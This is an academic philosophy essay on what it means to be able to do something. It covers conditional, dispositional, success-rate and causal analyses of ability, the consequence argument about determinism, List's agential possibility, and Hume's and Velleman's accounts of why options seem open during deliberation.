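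Vetter and Jaster test this reply by changing Betty's coma. In their version, it prevents her from having any thoughts, desires or intentions but damages none of the mechanisms by which one mental state would lead to another. She still has every disposition in the bundle, since each would operate if something triggered it, but there is a good sense in which she can't add 279 and 315 in her head. They conclude that an agent with an ability must be able to start the action, whereas a disposition requires only a mechanism that would respond if something else triggered it.

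I think this is a gap in the theory. Still, Vihvelin's bundle of dispositions suggests a way to distinguish the two men. A spare ticket or a good review might persuade the man in the street to go to the theatre, so he can respond to reasons for going. No ordinary reason would get the other man to touch the sweet. The next section, on determinism, discusses whether responsiveness to reasons is enough when earlier causes have already fixed which reasons will move someone.

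Vetter and Jaster also argue that some abilities are too unreliable to be dispositions. A disposition has to show itself fairly often in the right conditions. Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but his attempts almost always fail, so he has no disposition to do it when he tries. A poet may write great poems without being disposed to write one whenever she tries, and trying may even get in her way.

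The philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested a link between ability and success that does not refer to trying. On one version, an ability to do A is a disposition to do A successfully when one does A at all. This definition credits people with abilities they lack. If Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in under five seconds, he would certainly have succeeded in running that fast, so by this definition he is able to do it.

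### Counting successes

Bolt's case suggests that the required reliability should vary with the action. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, builds this into a theory she calls the success view. In simplified form, and for intentional actions only:

An agent is able to perform an action if and only if the agent performs it in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to perform it.

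Suppose that a good golfer and a beginner putt on the same green with the following success rates, and that "large enough" means at least half.

| Relevant situations | Good golfer | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Two-metre putts in calm weather | 8 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Two-metre putts in a gale | 3 in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| Two-metre putts, half in each kind of weather | 11 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Twenty-centimetre putts in calm weather | 10 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

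A good golfer can hole a two-metre putt in calm weather but not in a gale, and a beginner can't do it in either. If both kinds of weather count equally, the good golfer only just qualifies as able to hole the putt. If only very short putts count, both players are able to hole them. Only the choice of situations changes across these cases, while the golfers' skills stay the same.

Success across a broad range of situations measures the golfer's general ability, while success across situations with today's wind and turf measures her specific ability. She misses this putt but succeeds in most of the situations, so she keeps the ability. But if the relevant situations had to match that putt in every detail, including whatever sent the ball wide, she would fail in all of them. The conditional analysis gave the wrong result on this narrow comparison.

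If the man with the aversion has it in every relevant situation and never intends to take a red sweet, there is no success rate to calculate. Jaster therefore also requires that the agent have the intention in some relevant situations. The man doesn't meet this requirement, so he lacks the ability. He would easily qualify if situations in which he had been cured also counted as relevant. So a theory based on success rates has to specify what to hold fixed about the agent's mind, as well as about external conditions such as the weather.

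The golfer's success rates don't depend on who is talking about her, but the speaker's interests determine which rate the word "able" refers to. A tournament selector and a friend on holiday will choose different situations and different thresholds. One may object that she then gains an ability when the conversation changes, which is odd. I don't find this objection convincing, because only the rate being discussed has changed. It is often more informative to give the rate and the conditions than to use the word "able".

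Shares of possible situations are also ambiguous, because the number of situations is presumably infinite. Even numbers seem to be only half of the whole numbers, but there are as many of them in the sense that each whole number can be paired with its own even number. Speaking of 8 in 10 possible putts therefore requires some way of weighting the possibilities, and different weightings will give different shares.

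High success rates don't guarantee control either. On the success view, Anna is able to leave on the train because she usually does so when she chooses to board, no matter how often the crowd carries her on when she chooses to stay behind.

Mayr and Vetter, in *Adaptive abilities*, complain that most theories address only whether an ability leads to success in certain possible situations and neglect how the agent exercises it. They think adaptivity helps to explain why abilities seem to put the agent in control. One might compare a golfer who holes 8 putts in 10 with a machine that has the same success rate but makes the same stroke every time. The golfer can watch the first putt run past on a wet green and hit the next one differently. Equal success rates may therefore come from different powers, and the difference is likely to show when conditions change.

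### Trying something else

In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan revised the conditional analysis, developing an idea of Roderick Chisholm's. Their version allows for an agent who does one thing by trying to do another. Mandelkern explains the reason for this change in a later paper, with the example of Mirabel, an excellent darts player who sees left and right reversed and doesn't know it. If she tries to hit the left side of the board, she hits the right. The conditional analysis implies that she can't hit the left side, but in an obvious sense she can, by aiming at the right. Similarly, a man named David can breathe normally for five minutes, but not by trying to, because he would then attend to his breathing and disrupt it. He could do it by trying to do something else, such as play the piano.

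Their *act conditional analysis* is:

S is able to do A if and only if there is an action B, practically available to S, such that S would do A if S tried to do B.

If X > Y means "if X were so, Y would be so", then the old definition was try(A) > A. The new one is ∃B (try(B) > A), where B ranges over the practically available actions. B is aiming right in Mirabel's case and playing the piano in David's.

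The restriction to practically available actions is meant to explain why someone can't do something he would do if he tried. Someone with plans to see a film may decline a dinner invitation by saying "I can't go", although he would get to the dinner if he tried. Mandelkern's explanation is that the speaker's other commitments make dinner practically unavailable in that conversation. The same explanation is supposed to apply to the sweets. The man would get one if he tried, but he can't, because taking one isn't practically available to him.

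For an action to be practically available, it is not enough that the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it. Suppose the man doesn't know about his aversion. He looks into the bowl, decides that a red sweet would be nice, and then finds that he cannot bring himself to reach for it. If being able to reasonably decide in favour of an action were enough, taking the sweet would have been available to him, and the definition would wrongly count him as able to take it.

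One could require instead that he be able to try. But trying to take a sweet is already a kind of acting, so this requirement uses the notion of ability that the definition was meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the similar difficulty of explaining what makes choosing the sweet available to one person and unavailable to another. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan never claimed to explain availability without mentioning abilities, and a definition can describe how people use "can" without providing that explanation. But the definition still leaves part of what an ability consists in unexplained.

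The definition also has an awkward consequence for the missed putt. The ball would have dropped if the golfer had aimed slightly to the left. If that stroke was practically available, she was able to hole the putt, as we wanted. But for most missed putts, even a beginner's, some slightly different stroke would have worked. Like Maisy at the safe, the beginner could produce the result by some action but doesn't know which one. To deny that the beginner can hole the putt, we have to make the list of available actions depend on what she knows.

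### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Most of these theorists assume that luck isn't enough for ability. Mandelkern and his co-authors agreed in 2017, but he has since changed his mind. In his argument, Susie is a wild darts player who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and there is an even chance that she will throw at three o'clock. The chance that she *will* hit a bullseye then is half of 0.1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent. Mandelkern thinks it is natural to put the chance that she will be *able* to hit one at 0.1 per cent, the same as the chance that she will succeed if she tries.

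If ability required control, the probability that Susie can hit a bullseye would have to be zero, because we already know that she has no control over whether she hits one. Mandelkern infers that any successful attempt, however lucky, shows that the person was able to do what they tried to do on that occasion. He applies this to Kenny's pack of cards too. If a woman wrongly thinks that she can influence the colour by concentrating, so that she might really try for red, he judges it 50 per cent likely that she can draw a red card.

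The evidence consists of Mandelkern's own judgments and what he calls informal polling, and he reports that some people who share his view of the darts find the cards unclear. People who hear the question about Susie may also be estimating how likely she is to succeed if she tries, without a firm view about ability. Mandelkern would answer that this is what the question means. More importantly, he limits the claim to particular occasions. He allows that the *general* ability to hit bullseyes may require control, so he can agree with Kenny that someone who hits one by luck may still lack that ability.

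If Mandelkern's conclusion is right, ability is easier to have but doesn't require control, so step 4 of the argument from imagination fails even when step 3 succeeds. The conclusion doesn't justify step 3 either. If Susie might hit the bullseye, she might turn out to be able to hit it, but it doesn't follow that she is able to.

### States that cause success

In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio takes the opposite view of luck. The proposal begins with how people talk about lotteries. If Ava has a ticket in a fair draw, it sounds wrong to say either that she is able to win or that she is unable to. A *presupposition* would explain this. "She has stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke, and if she never did, both the sentence and its denial sound wrong.

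For Santorio, "S is able to do A" is true if S does A in at least one possible world that fits the circumstances. It also presupposes that in every such world where S does A, some state of S is causally sufficient for it, given the background conditions. The lottery sentence doesn't meet this presupposition because nothing about Ava would be enough to make her win.

Santorio defines causal sufficiency with a *causal model*, which is a set of variables and equations that show how some of them depend on others. For an expert darts player, four variables will do, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. I is whether she intends to throw at the target, M is whether she makes the right movement, C is whether conditions are favourable, and T is whether she hits the target. The equations are:

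- M = I
- T = min(C, M)

In the second equation, T is the smaller of C and M, so she hits the target only when both are 1. When conditions are favourable (C = 1), her intention (I = 1) produces the right movement (M = 1) and then a hit (T = 1). No other outcome fits the equations, so her intention is causally sufficient. A novice's movement also depends on luck (L), so we can write M = min(I, L). Even in perfect conditions, a novice who intends to throw may miss, because L may be 0.

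On this account, the man can't take the red sweet if the circumstances include his aversion, because he doesn't take it in any world that fits them. The golfer is a harder case for the account. If a gust of wind turned her ball, the conditions weren't favourable, and we can say that her intention would have been sufficient in still air. But if she misses two putts in ten because her hands are slightly unsteady, her intention is never sufficient, and "she is able to hole this putt" has no true reading even for the eight that go in. That is a stricter standard for ability than most people would apply.

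Mandelkern objects that the presupposition also gives the wrong answer about chances. If someone asks us how likely it is that a lifelong teetotaller has quit drinking, we reject the question or answer zero. If Santorio is right, we should respond the same way to the question about Susie and the bullseye, but a small positive number seems sensible. Santorio's theory explains why we hesitate to call a lucky person either able or unable, while Mandelkern's explains how we can give odds. I doubt either body of evidence settles the matter.

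Santorio and Mandelkern disagree about whether ability has to involve trying. Santorio points out that we say steel is able to withstand a certain pressure, though steel doesn't try to do anything. Mandelkern suggests that when we say a lift is able to carry three thousand pounds, we leave out the person who would try, and are talking about what would happen if somebody loaded the lift.

### Powers, options and obstacles

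Some philosophers doubt that any of these definitions can succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2025 by John Maier and Sophie Kikkert, describes several alternatives. Barbara Vetter treats ability as a kind of *potentiality*, a power that belongs to a thing itself and is more basic than facts about possible worlds. Her potentialities obey the principles about possibility that Kenny rejected for ability, so she needs some further explanation of his cases. Helen Steward holds that agents have two-way powers, which they can use or not use even with all earlier conditions held fixed. A fragile glass has no such power over whether it breaks when struck. Steward's account matters most for the dispute over determinism.

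Maier takes options, the actions open to an agent, as basic and treats a general ability as a certain pattern of them. He holds that we cannot analyse options by counting possible worlds, so he deliberately leaves them undefined.

David Lewis tried to go further in a sketch published after his death. He proposed, roughly, that someone can do A if some basic action, such as moving a hand in a certain way, would amount to doing A, and there is no obstacle to her performing that action. Whether the man can take the red sweet then depends on whether an aversion is an obstacle. It clearly seems to be one, whereas a mild preference for the green sweets does not. Lewis only began to say what an obstacle is, and much of the difficulty in explaining ability seems to lie in that question.

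### Evidence for an ability

Suppose a golf club wants to know whether a new member is able to hole a two-metre putt. On the conditional analysis, she is able to if and only if she would hole it if she tried, so a single attempt settles the question for that occasion. A dispositionalist considers the player herself, including her eyesight, her training and the steadiness of her hands, and would not take a miss in a gale to show that she lacks the ability.

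On the success view, the club needs to count how many putts the player holes. Ten putts are too few for much confidence, because a player whose true rate is 5 in 10 will hole eight or more in about one set of ten out of every eighteen. The club also has to choose putts that resemble those it cares about, because a good record on the practice green may not carry over to a tournament. On Santorio's account, the club would look for anything besides the player's intention that affects whether the ball drops. It could vary the noise, the light or the pressure on her and see whether the ball still dropped.

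To test her ability under the act conditional analysis, the club has to search for a stroke that works. If she keeps missing to the right, the club can ask her to aim further left. A success would show that some stroke works, though she may have to learn which one before she can use it on purpose.

At home, without a putter, a golfer can only imagine the putt. Imagining it can be evidence for the conditional "if I tried, I would hole it" when she pictures the stroke as well as the result and knows her own putting. She could estimate her success rate this way only if she imagined misses about as often as she really misses, and if she knows her record well enough to do that, she could consult it instead. Imagination is more useful for finding another stroke, since she may think of aiming left before she has tried it.

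The man with the aversion may not realize, when he imagines taking a red sweet, that he is unable to do it. He can picture himself reaching into the bowl and taking one out, and his arm would work just as he pictures it, but he is picturing himself without the aversion.

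## Whether an agent could have done otherwise if its choice was determined

Anna stayed at home instead of catching the nine o'clock train only because she preferred to drink her coffee, so most theories of ability imply that she was able to catch it. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature had already settled that she would stay at home. *Incompatibilists* think this means she could not have caught the train, while *compatibilists* think she could have. If the incompatibilists are right, nobody in a deterministic world is ever able to do anything except what they actually do, however many other futures they can imagine.

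Physics has not settled whether our world is deterministic. List (2023) points out in *Agential possibilities* that quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and that nobody has yet unified it with general relativity. The dispute is therefore about what would follow if determinism were true.

### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for incompatibilism. Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, quotes an informal version. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born isn't up to us, and neither are the laws of nature. So the consequences of these things, including what we do now, aren't up to us either.

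Van Inwagen also gave a formal version in 1983, which Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, set out in full. Let P₀ describe the complete state of the world at some moment in the distant past, and let L state all the laws of nature. P can be any truth about what someone later does, such as "Anna stays in her kitchen". Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The argument uses two rules:

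- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as 41 × 43 = 1,763.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If Anna has no choice about the signal failing, and no choice about the railway cancelling the train if the signal fails, then she has no choice about the cancellation.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. □((P₀ ∧ L) → P). This is what determinism says.
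2. □(P₀ → (L → P)). This rearranges line 1.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀. Nobody has any choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So Anna had no choice about staying in her kitchen, and the same reasoning applies to everything anyone has ever done. Lines 1, 4 and 6 are the premises. *Libertarians*, who believe that we have free will and that it requires indeterminism, accept the reasoning and reject line 1. Compatibilists have to reject line 4, line 6 or one of the rules.

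### A coin that stays in a pocket

Alpha has had few critics, but in 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta fails. They first proved that anyone who accepts both rules must also accept a third, that Np and Nq together imply N(p ∧ q). Necessarily, if p, then if q, then both p and q. Alpha implies that nobody has a choice about this conditional, and applying Beta twice then gives N(p ∧ q).

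Suppose Anna has a fair coin in her pocket and leaves it there all day. The coin doesn't land heads, and she had no choice about that, because she could have tossed it but could not have made it land heads. It doesn't land tails either, and she had no choice about that for the same reason. By the third rule, she had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But she did have a choice about that, since she could have tossed it. Kenny's pack of cards raises the same problem, because he could pick a card that was red or black but could not pick a red card on request, or a black one.

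Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed the meaning of N. On his new definition, people have no choice about a truth only if everything they are able to do would guarantee it. Anna could have tossed the coin, and it might have landed heads, so "the coin does not land heads" no longer counts as a truth she had no choice about. Sekatskaya and Schurz report Lynne Baker's objection that under the new definition nobody can ensure anything except the whole actual world. If she is right, the argument would imply that we have no choices even if determinism is false.

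A simpler repair keeps N unchanged and replaces Beta. *Freedom and the Open Future* uses a rule from Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield that allows Nq to be inferred from Np and □(p → q). The argument then has to combine the past and the laws in a single premise, N(P₀ ∧ L), and the conclusion follows in one step. The coin is not a counterexample to this rule, because neither "the coin does not land heads" nor "the coin does not land tails" guarantees by itself that the coin lands neither way.

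The counterexample therefore refutes one of van Inwagen's rules but does little to show that Anna could have done otherwise. Few people who believe that nobody has a choice about the past, and that nobody has a choice about the laws, will object to saying that nobody has a choice about the two together.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

In 1981 David Lewis supposed that his hand was at rest and that determinism was true, and claimed that he was still able to raise it. If he had raised it, either the past would have been different or a law of nature would have been broken, and he chose the second answer. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, Uzquiano quotes Lewis's imagined opponent, who asks whether Lewis can also bend spoons, given how easily he can break the laws of nature.

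Lewis replied that the opponent had confused two claims:

- **Weak thesis:** there is an action open to me, and had I taken it, some law of nature would have been broken.
- **Strong thesis:** I can break a law of nature myself, either by what I do or by what my action causes.

Lewis accepted the weak thesis and denied the strong one, and Anna's case shows the difference. On his account, the possible world most like ours in which she leaves for the station matches ours until shortly before she leaves. Then some small event occurs that our laws forbid, perhaps in her brain, and she gets up and goes. Her walk to the station doesn't violate any law. It doesn't cause the violation either, because the small event came first.

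Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, points out that Lewis has to reject the principle that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The principle fails in ordinary cases. Anna can travel on the nine o'clock train, and if she did, the driver would have turned up for work that morning, but she can't make the driver turn up.

Lewis's distinction also gives "no choice about" two meanings. On the strong meaning, Anna has no choice about something if she can't cause it to be false. She can't cause the past or the laws to be different, so the premises are true. But it doesn't follow that she can't cause it to be false that she stays in her kitchen, so the rule fails. On the weak meaning, she has no choice about something if she can't do anything such that, if she did it, that thing would be false. The rule then holds, but Lewis denies the premise about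 the laws, because Anna can leave for the station. The argument therefore needs one meaning for its premises and another for its rule. Lewis didn't put his reply quite this way because, as Šuster explains in *Arguing about Free Will*, he was answering van Inwagen's original 1975 version, which doesn't mention Beta.

Other compatibilists hold the laws fixed and deny the premise about the past. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that if two worlds obey the same deterministic laws and differ at one moment, they differ at every earlier moment too. So if Anna had gone to the station and no law had been broken, the world would have been at least slightly different at every earlier moment. These compatibilists accept this and say that she could have done something such that the past would have been different, though she couldn't have changed the past by doing it.

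### What incompatibilists answer

The train driver example helps Lewis less than it first seems to, because the driver did turn up. Suppose that he had stayed in bed and nobody else could drive the train. We would then say that Anna could not travel on it, rather than that she could and that the driver would have got up if she had. An incompatibilist can argue that determinism puts her in the same position, because going to the station would have required a different past or a break in the laws, and she could not bring about either. John Martin Fischer's general principle is that an agent can do something only if doing it could be an extension of the actual past, with the laws held fixed.

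A compatibilist will answer that the cases differ. With the driver in bed, Anna would not have travelled even if she had chosen to. With the driver at work, she would have travelled if she had chosen to, and the only thing missing was something that would have led her to choose it. This is Schopenhauer's question about the man in the street again, and the compatibilist can't just say that missing causes of a choice never matter, because they did matter for Lehrer's man, whose aversion kept him from choosing a red sweet.

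Lewis returned to the problem in his late sketch about obstacles. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat* that by an obstacle he meant a "robust preventer" of the action. On a natural reading, the aversion is robust because it would keep the man from the red sweets in many slightly different situations, whereas Anna's wish to finish her coffee would not stop her leaving if her trip mattered a little more. This is a real difference, but an incompatibilist can still say that the trip did not matter a little more, and that in her actual situation Anna was bound to stay.

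According to Beebee's *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, van Inwagen also answered Lewis directly, claiming that anyone who acts freely in a deterministic world needs the ability to perform miracles. Beebee rejects this claim, but she thinks Lewis's own view of laws leaves him unable to rule out such an ability. She proposes to fix this with a broadly conditional account of ability, which incompatibilists tend to reject.

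*Freedom and the Open Future* describes the result as a stalemate. Incompatibilists deny that anyone has even the weak power over the past or the laws, but a compatibilist who thinks that Anna could have gone to the station already believes she has it. So the argument is unlikely to convert a compatibilist. It does show that compatibilists have to accept that people are often able to do things they would have done only if the past or the laws had been different. Many philosophers find that too much to accept.

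### Two physical states and one state of mind

The German philosopher Christian List thinks compatibilists can avoid this drawback. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), he agrees with incompatibilists that having an alternative means it is possible to take it, not merely that one would take it if one tried. But he denies that determinism removes such possibilities, because he thinks there is more than one kind of possibility.

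A small model has two possible physical states at ten to nine, s₁ and s₂, and the laws of nature lead from each to a single result a minute later.

| Physical state at 8.50 | Anna's state of mind at 8.50 | Physical state at 8.51 | What Anna does |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Undecided between coffee and train | s₃ | Stays |
| s₂ | Undecided between coffee and train | s₄ | Leaves |

The physical level is deterministic, since s₁ always leads to s₃ and s₂ always leads to s₄. But s₁ and s₂ differ only in details, such as the positions of a few molecules, that don't affect what Anna believes or wants, so her state of mind is the same in both. If we describe the world only in terms of what she thinks and does, the same state at 8.50 leads to her staying in one history and leaving in the other.

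List calls an action *agentially possible* at a given time if the agent performs it in some history whose agent-level description matches that of the actual history up to that time. By this definition, Anna could have stayed and could have left, though only one future was physically possible. The model has to assume that her state of mind can't differ unless something physical differs (*supervenience*), and that different physical states can produce the same state of mind.

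List gives two reasons for describing Anna in this way when we ask what she could have done. The first is that we normally do. People who say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar mean that he could have done so given his capacities as an agent, not given the position of every particle in Rome. The second, which List develops in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, is that our best explanations of human behaviour treat people as choosing between several options. Economics and psychology depend on that assumption. Such options don't have to appear in quantum mechanics to be real, any more than unemployment does.

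The account gives a good answer about Lehrer's man. If his aversion is as strong as the example requires, no physical state that produces it will lead him to take a red sweet, so taking one is not agentially possible for him. List also accepts that his view would be false if psychology were deterministic. If everyone with exactly Anna's beliefs and desires stayed at home, she could not have left.

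### Whether the fork is only ignorance

The most common objection to List's account is that the fork in the model exists only for people who can't observe Anna's molecules. An observer who knew that she was in state s₁ would also know that she was about to stay.

List replies that the fork doesn't depend on what anyone knows. In the model, one state at the level of agents doesn't determine the next, which is what indeterminism at that level means. Even an observer who knew the state of every molecule would find that the state of mind in the table leads to different actions in different histories. List adds that we can't assume there is a lowest level of description that overrides the others. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

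List is right that the fork doesn't depend on what anyone knows, but it doesn't follow that Anna could have taken the other branch. Suppose a shuffled pack of cards lies face down with the ace of spades on top. The description "a shuffled pack" is consistent with a red card on top, and that doesn't depend on what anyone knows either. Yet we wouldn't say that this pack, in the order it was in, could have had a red card on top. List would answer that we describe the pack loosely because we can't see the cards, whereas we need psychological descriptions to explain what people do. He makes a good case that we need them for explanation. If one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day, a description of the drivers' molecules won't show what the two trips have in common. But the description that best explains someone's action need not settle what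 else they could have done in their exact situation.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, makes a related objection. List's definition holds fixed only the past as described at the level of agents, and the dispute is over whether the physical past should be held fixed as well. Birch therefore starts without assuming which futures are open to an agent. He then adds the principle that a future is open to an agent only if it is also physically open. In the table, Anna is in fact in s₁, and she leaves only in the history that begins with s₂. Leaving would have required a different physical state at 8.50, so by Birch's principle it was not open to her.

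With that principle, Birch can rebuild the consequence argument. Let Ψ state which physical states give rise to which states of agents. Nobody has any choice about the distant past, the laws or Ψ, and together these guarantee that Anna stays. List has called mixing levels in this way a category mistake. Birch points out that people do it all the time, for example when they say they can't stop a virus mutating. He grants that a compatibilist may reject his linking principle, but List's definition alone gives an incompatibilist no reason to reject it.

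Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List still relies on a hypothetical notion of possibility, although List set out to avoid one. As the table suggests, "Anna could have left" in effect means that she would have left if her molecules had been arranged as in s₂. That is a claim about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, much like the claims other compatibilists make.

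Agential possibility is also weaker than control. A novice's state of mind before a throw is consistent with the dart hitting the bull and with it hitting the wall, so both are agentially possible. List recognises this problem in a footnote and mentions that one could also require that the agent would succeed if she tried. His account of free will requires more than alternatives. An agent must also act in pursuit of goals and cause her actions through her intentions. Her intention causes the action, in his sense, if she would act that way with the intention and would not without it.

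None of these three conditions involves biology, and in 2025 List and the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela each published a paper applying conditions of this kind to AI systems. If we can best explain a program's behaviour by treating it as pursuing goals and choosing between options, List's argument about people seems to extend to the program. One objection is that engineers can often restart a program from a saved state with the same inputs and get the same action every time. If its goals and information always lead to one action, then by List's own standard it has no alternatives, even at the level of agents. Someone defending the extension to AI would have to describe the program's goals and information in less detail than the saved state does, and explain why that description is right.

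### Imagination as part of control

Some philosophers think the dispute gives too much weight to the ability to do otherwise. Kittle describes an example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones is thinking about killing Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him kill Smith if he shows any sign of changing his mind. Jones goes ahead on his own, and the device does nothing. He seems responsible for the killing even though he could not have avoided it.

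The American philosopher Eddy Nahmias complains that debates about free will have been "overly obsessed" with determinism. Nahmias, in *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, treats free will as a set of capacities that people have to different degrees. A person who makes a decision may need to:

1. recognise that there is a decision to make;
2. imagine various options and where they might lead;
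3. evaluate them in the light of her desires, values and plans;
4. select one;
5. form the intentions needed to carry it out;
6. use willpower if she is tempted to do something else.

He adds a seventh capacity, the ability to form habits and arrange one's surroundings to act well without deliberating each time. People also differ in their opportunities to use these capacities, since someone tired or rushed may have little chance to think of a better plan.

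Nahmias thinks that philosophers have neglected imagination in particular. People usually can't choose an option that hasn't occurred to them, so what they imagine affects what they do. If Anna misses the train and never thinks of the bus, she won't take it, even if it stops outside her door. He notes that for most of history women grew up without the opportunity to imagine many of the lives open to men, so an external restriction became an internal one as well.

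On this view, imagination helps people control what they do, but imagining an action doesn't prove that they can do it. The man with the aversion has the second capacity, since he can picture himself taking a red sweet, but he lacks something he needs later in the process. Even the second capacity is only partly under our control, because we don't decide which ideas come to mind. Nahmias admits that when someone overlooks a better option, it is often hard to tell whether she could have thought of it.

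A brain in a deterministic world could represent several futures, compare them, and produce whichever action it selected. One objection is that nobody in such a world could have used these capacities differently. Nahmias, who mostly assumes compatibilism rather than arguing for it at length, replies that free will doesn't require the ability to do otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature, though he expects many incompatibilists to be dissatisfied. His account explains well why one person has more control than another, but it doesn't answer the consequence argument.

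### An open future

The philosopher Helen Steward thinks that agency itself is incompatible with determinism, because agents *settle* matters when they act, and nobody can settle a matter that is no longer open. If determinism is true, the past and the laws settled long ago that Anna would stay at home, so she had nothing left to settle at ten to nine. Compatibilists can use "settle" in a weaker sense, in which several events can settle the same matter because the outcome depends on each of them. Anna's choice then settles whether she goes even if earlier events settle it too.

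*Freedom and the Open Future* goes further than Steward and argues that freedom requires more than indeterminism. Suppose several futures are physically possible, but there is already a fact about which one will happen. If Jill is going to take a certain train in 2030, then "Jill takes the train in 2030" was true millions of years ago. The paper argues that this also leaves her nothing to settle. It concludes that there must be no actual future yet, and that every statement about the future is false unless the past and the laws guarantee it. On this view, if it is still up to Jill whether she takes the train, then "Jill takes the train in 2030" and "Jill does not take the train in 2030" are both false today. In 2030 one of them becomes true, and her freedom includes the ability to bring about that change.

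It is strange to call both statements false, since the second looks like the denial of the first. The view is consistent only if the second also means that there is a future in which Jill stays off the train. It is also doubtful that Jill lacks control if the first statement is true. Perhaps it has always been true only because of what she will decide in 2030, and would always have been false if she were going to decide otherwise. The paper replies that she would then have no power to change anything within the actual course of events. But she may not need that power, because whether she travels still depends on what she chooses. The paper concedes that readers who don't share Steward's intuition about settling can treat its conclusions as conditional on that intuition.

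If the paper is right, Anna was free to catch the train only if the future was still open at ten to nine. She couldn't have found out whether it was open by picturing herself on the platform, because she would have pictured the same thing in a deterministic world where she had the same thoughts.

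## Why alternatives seem open during deliberation

Before Anna decided what to do, staying at home and catching the train both seemed open to her. Philosophers disagree about why options seem open in this way, and the explanation affects how much she should trust the appearance. For example, learning how light travels from an apple to the eye gives us more reason to trust what we see, because the apple is part of the explanation. We would have less reason to trust it if we learned that we would seem to see an apple even if none were there.

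### Hume on the feeling of liberty

In 1644 Descartes wrote that we grasp nothing more evidently than the freedom and indifference within us. Wood (2014) explains in *Hume and the phenomenology of agency* that many people argued for free will in the same way over the next hundred years. Hume replied in Book 2, Part 3, section 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* and repeated the reply in a footnote to section 8 of his 1748 *Enquiry*.

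Hume distinguishes two kinds of liberty in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will*. A person has *liberty of spontaneity* when she acts as she wills and nobody uses violence against her. She would have *liberty of indifference* only if no cause made her action necessary. Hume thought people have the first kind and confuse it with the second, of which they have only a "false" sensation.

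He explained the sensation partly by his theory of necessity. On that theory, we call an event necessary when events of its kind regularly follow events of another kind, so that our minds pass from one to the other. A neighbour who knows how Anna feels about coffee will infer that she will stay at home. Anna doesn't usually draw such inferences about herself while she is choosing, so she feels no necessity in her choice and easily concludes that there is none.

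Imagination strengthens the mistaken belief that we could have chosen otherwise. If Anna stays home and a friend later tells her that she couldn't have gone out, she imagines choosing to go and takes this as proof that she could have. If the friend still doubts it, she may go out the next morning. Hume argued that she then has a new motive, to show that she is free. An onlooker who knew about that motive could have predicted her choice.

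This is a good objection to using the image as proof, but it doesn't show that anything necessitated Anna's first choice. Hume's argument for necessity relied on the regularity of human conduct. He held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that hidden causes are at work where conduct looks irregular, and that the indifference is only in our judgement, because we know too little. Someone who thinks some irregularity is real can accept his account of the image without agreeing that the sensation is false.

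### Predictions that make themselves true

In the 1980s the American philosopher David Velleman proposed that a decision is a kind of belief about what one will do. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, compares his account with several others, using the example of Tamsin, who is deliberating about whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some motivation to do each. Velleman adds that every agent has a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. This gives Tamsin a further motive to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she'll go to bed, the extra motive may be enough to make that belief true, and the same goes for believing that she'll stay up.

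Velleman says that Tamsin therefore has *epistemic freedom*, meaning that she can affirm any of several incompatible statements without risk of being wrong. He illustrates it with a case adapted from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient wherever the doctor says. Suppose the doctor also knows what he is about to say. His evidence then includes three statements:

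- If he says "the operating theatre", the nurse will take the patient there.
- If he says "the ward", the nurse will take the patient there.
- He will say "the operating theatre".

The first and third statements together prove that the patient is going to the operating theatre. But the second is still true, so the doctor would also be right if he said "the ward". He may therefore contradict what his evidence as a whole proves and still predict correctly.

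An agent making a decision is like a doctor who says where a patient will go next and then, acting as the nurse, takes the patient there. On Velleman's account, the agent knows that she would be right whichever action she predicted, and she mistakes this freedom to predict either action for a real possibility that she will do either. The inference is invalid, because it can be true that the doctor would be right whichever destination he named, even when everything else in the situation guarantees that he will say "the operating theatre".

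Still, the doctor controls where the patient goes, since the patient's destination varies with what the doctor says. So if Velleman is right, the appearance of openness is a poor reason to think a choice is undetermined, but it need not mislead anyone about control. Tamsin has epistemic freedom only if she knows that her belief would make itself true, and she might not know this if she had evidence that someone had glued her to her armchair.

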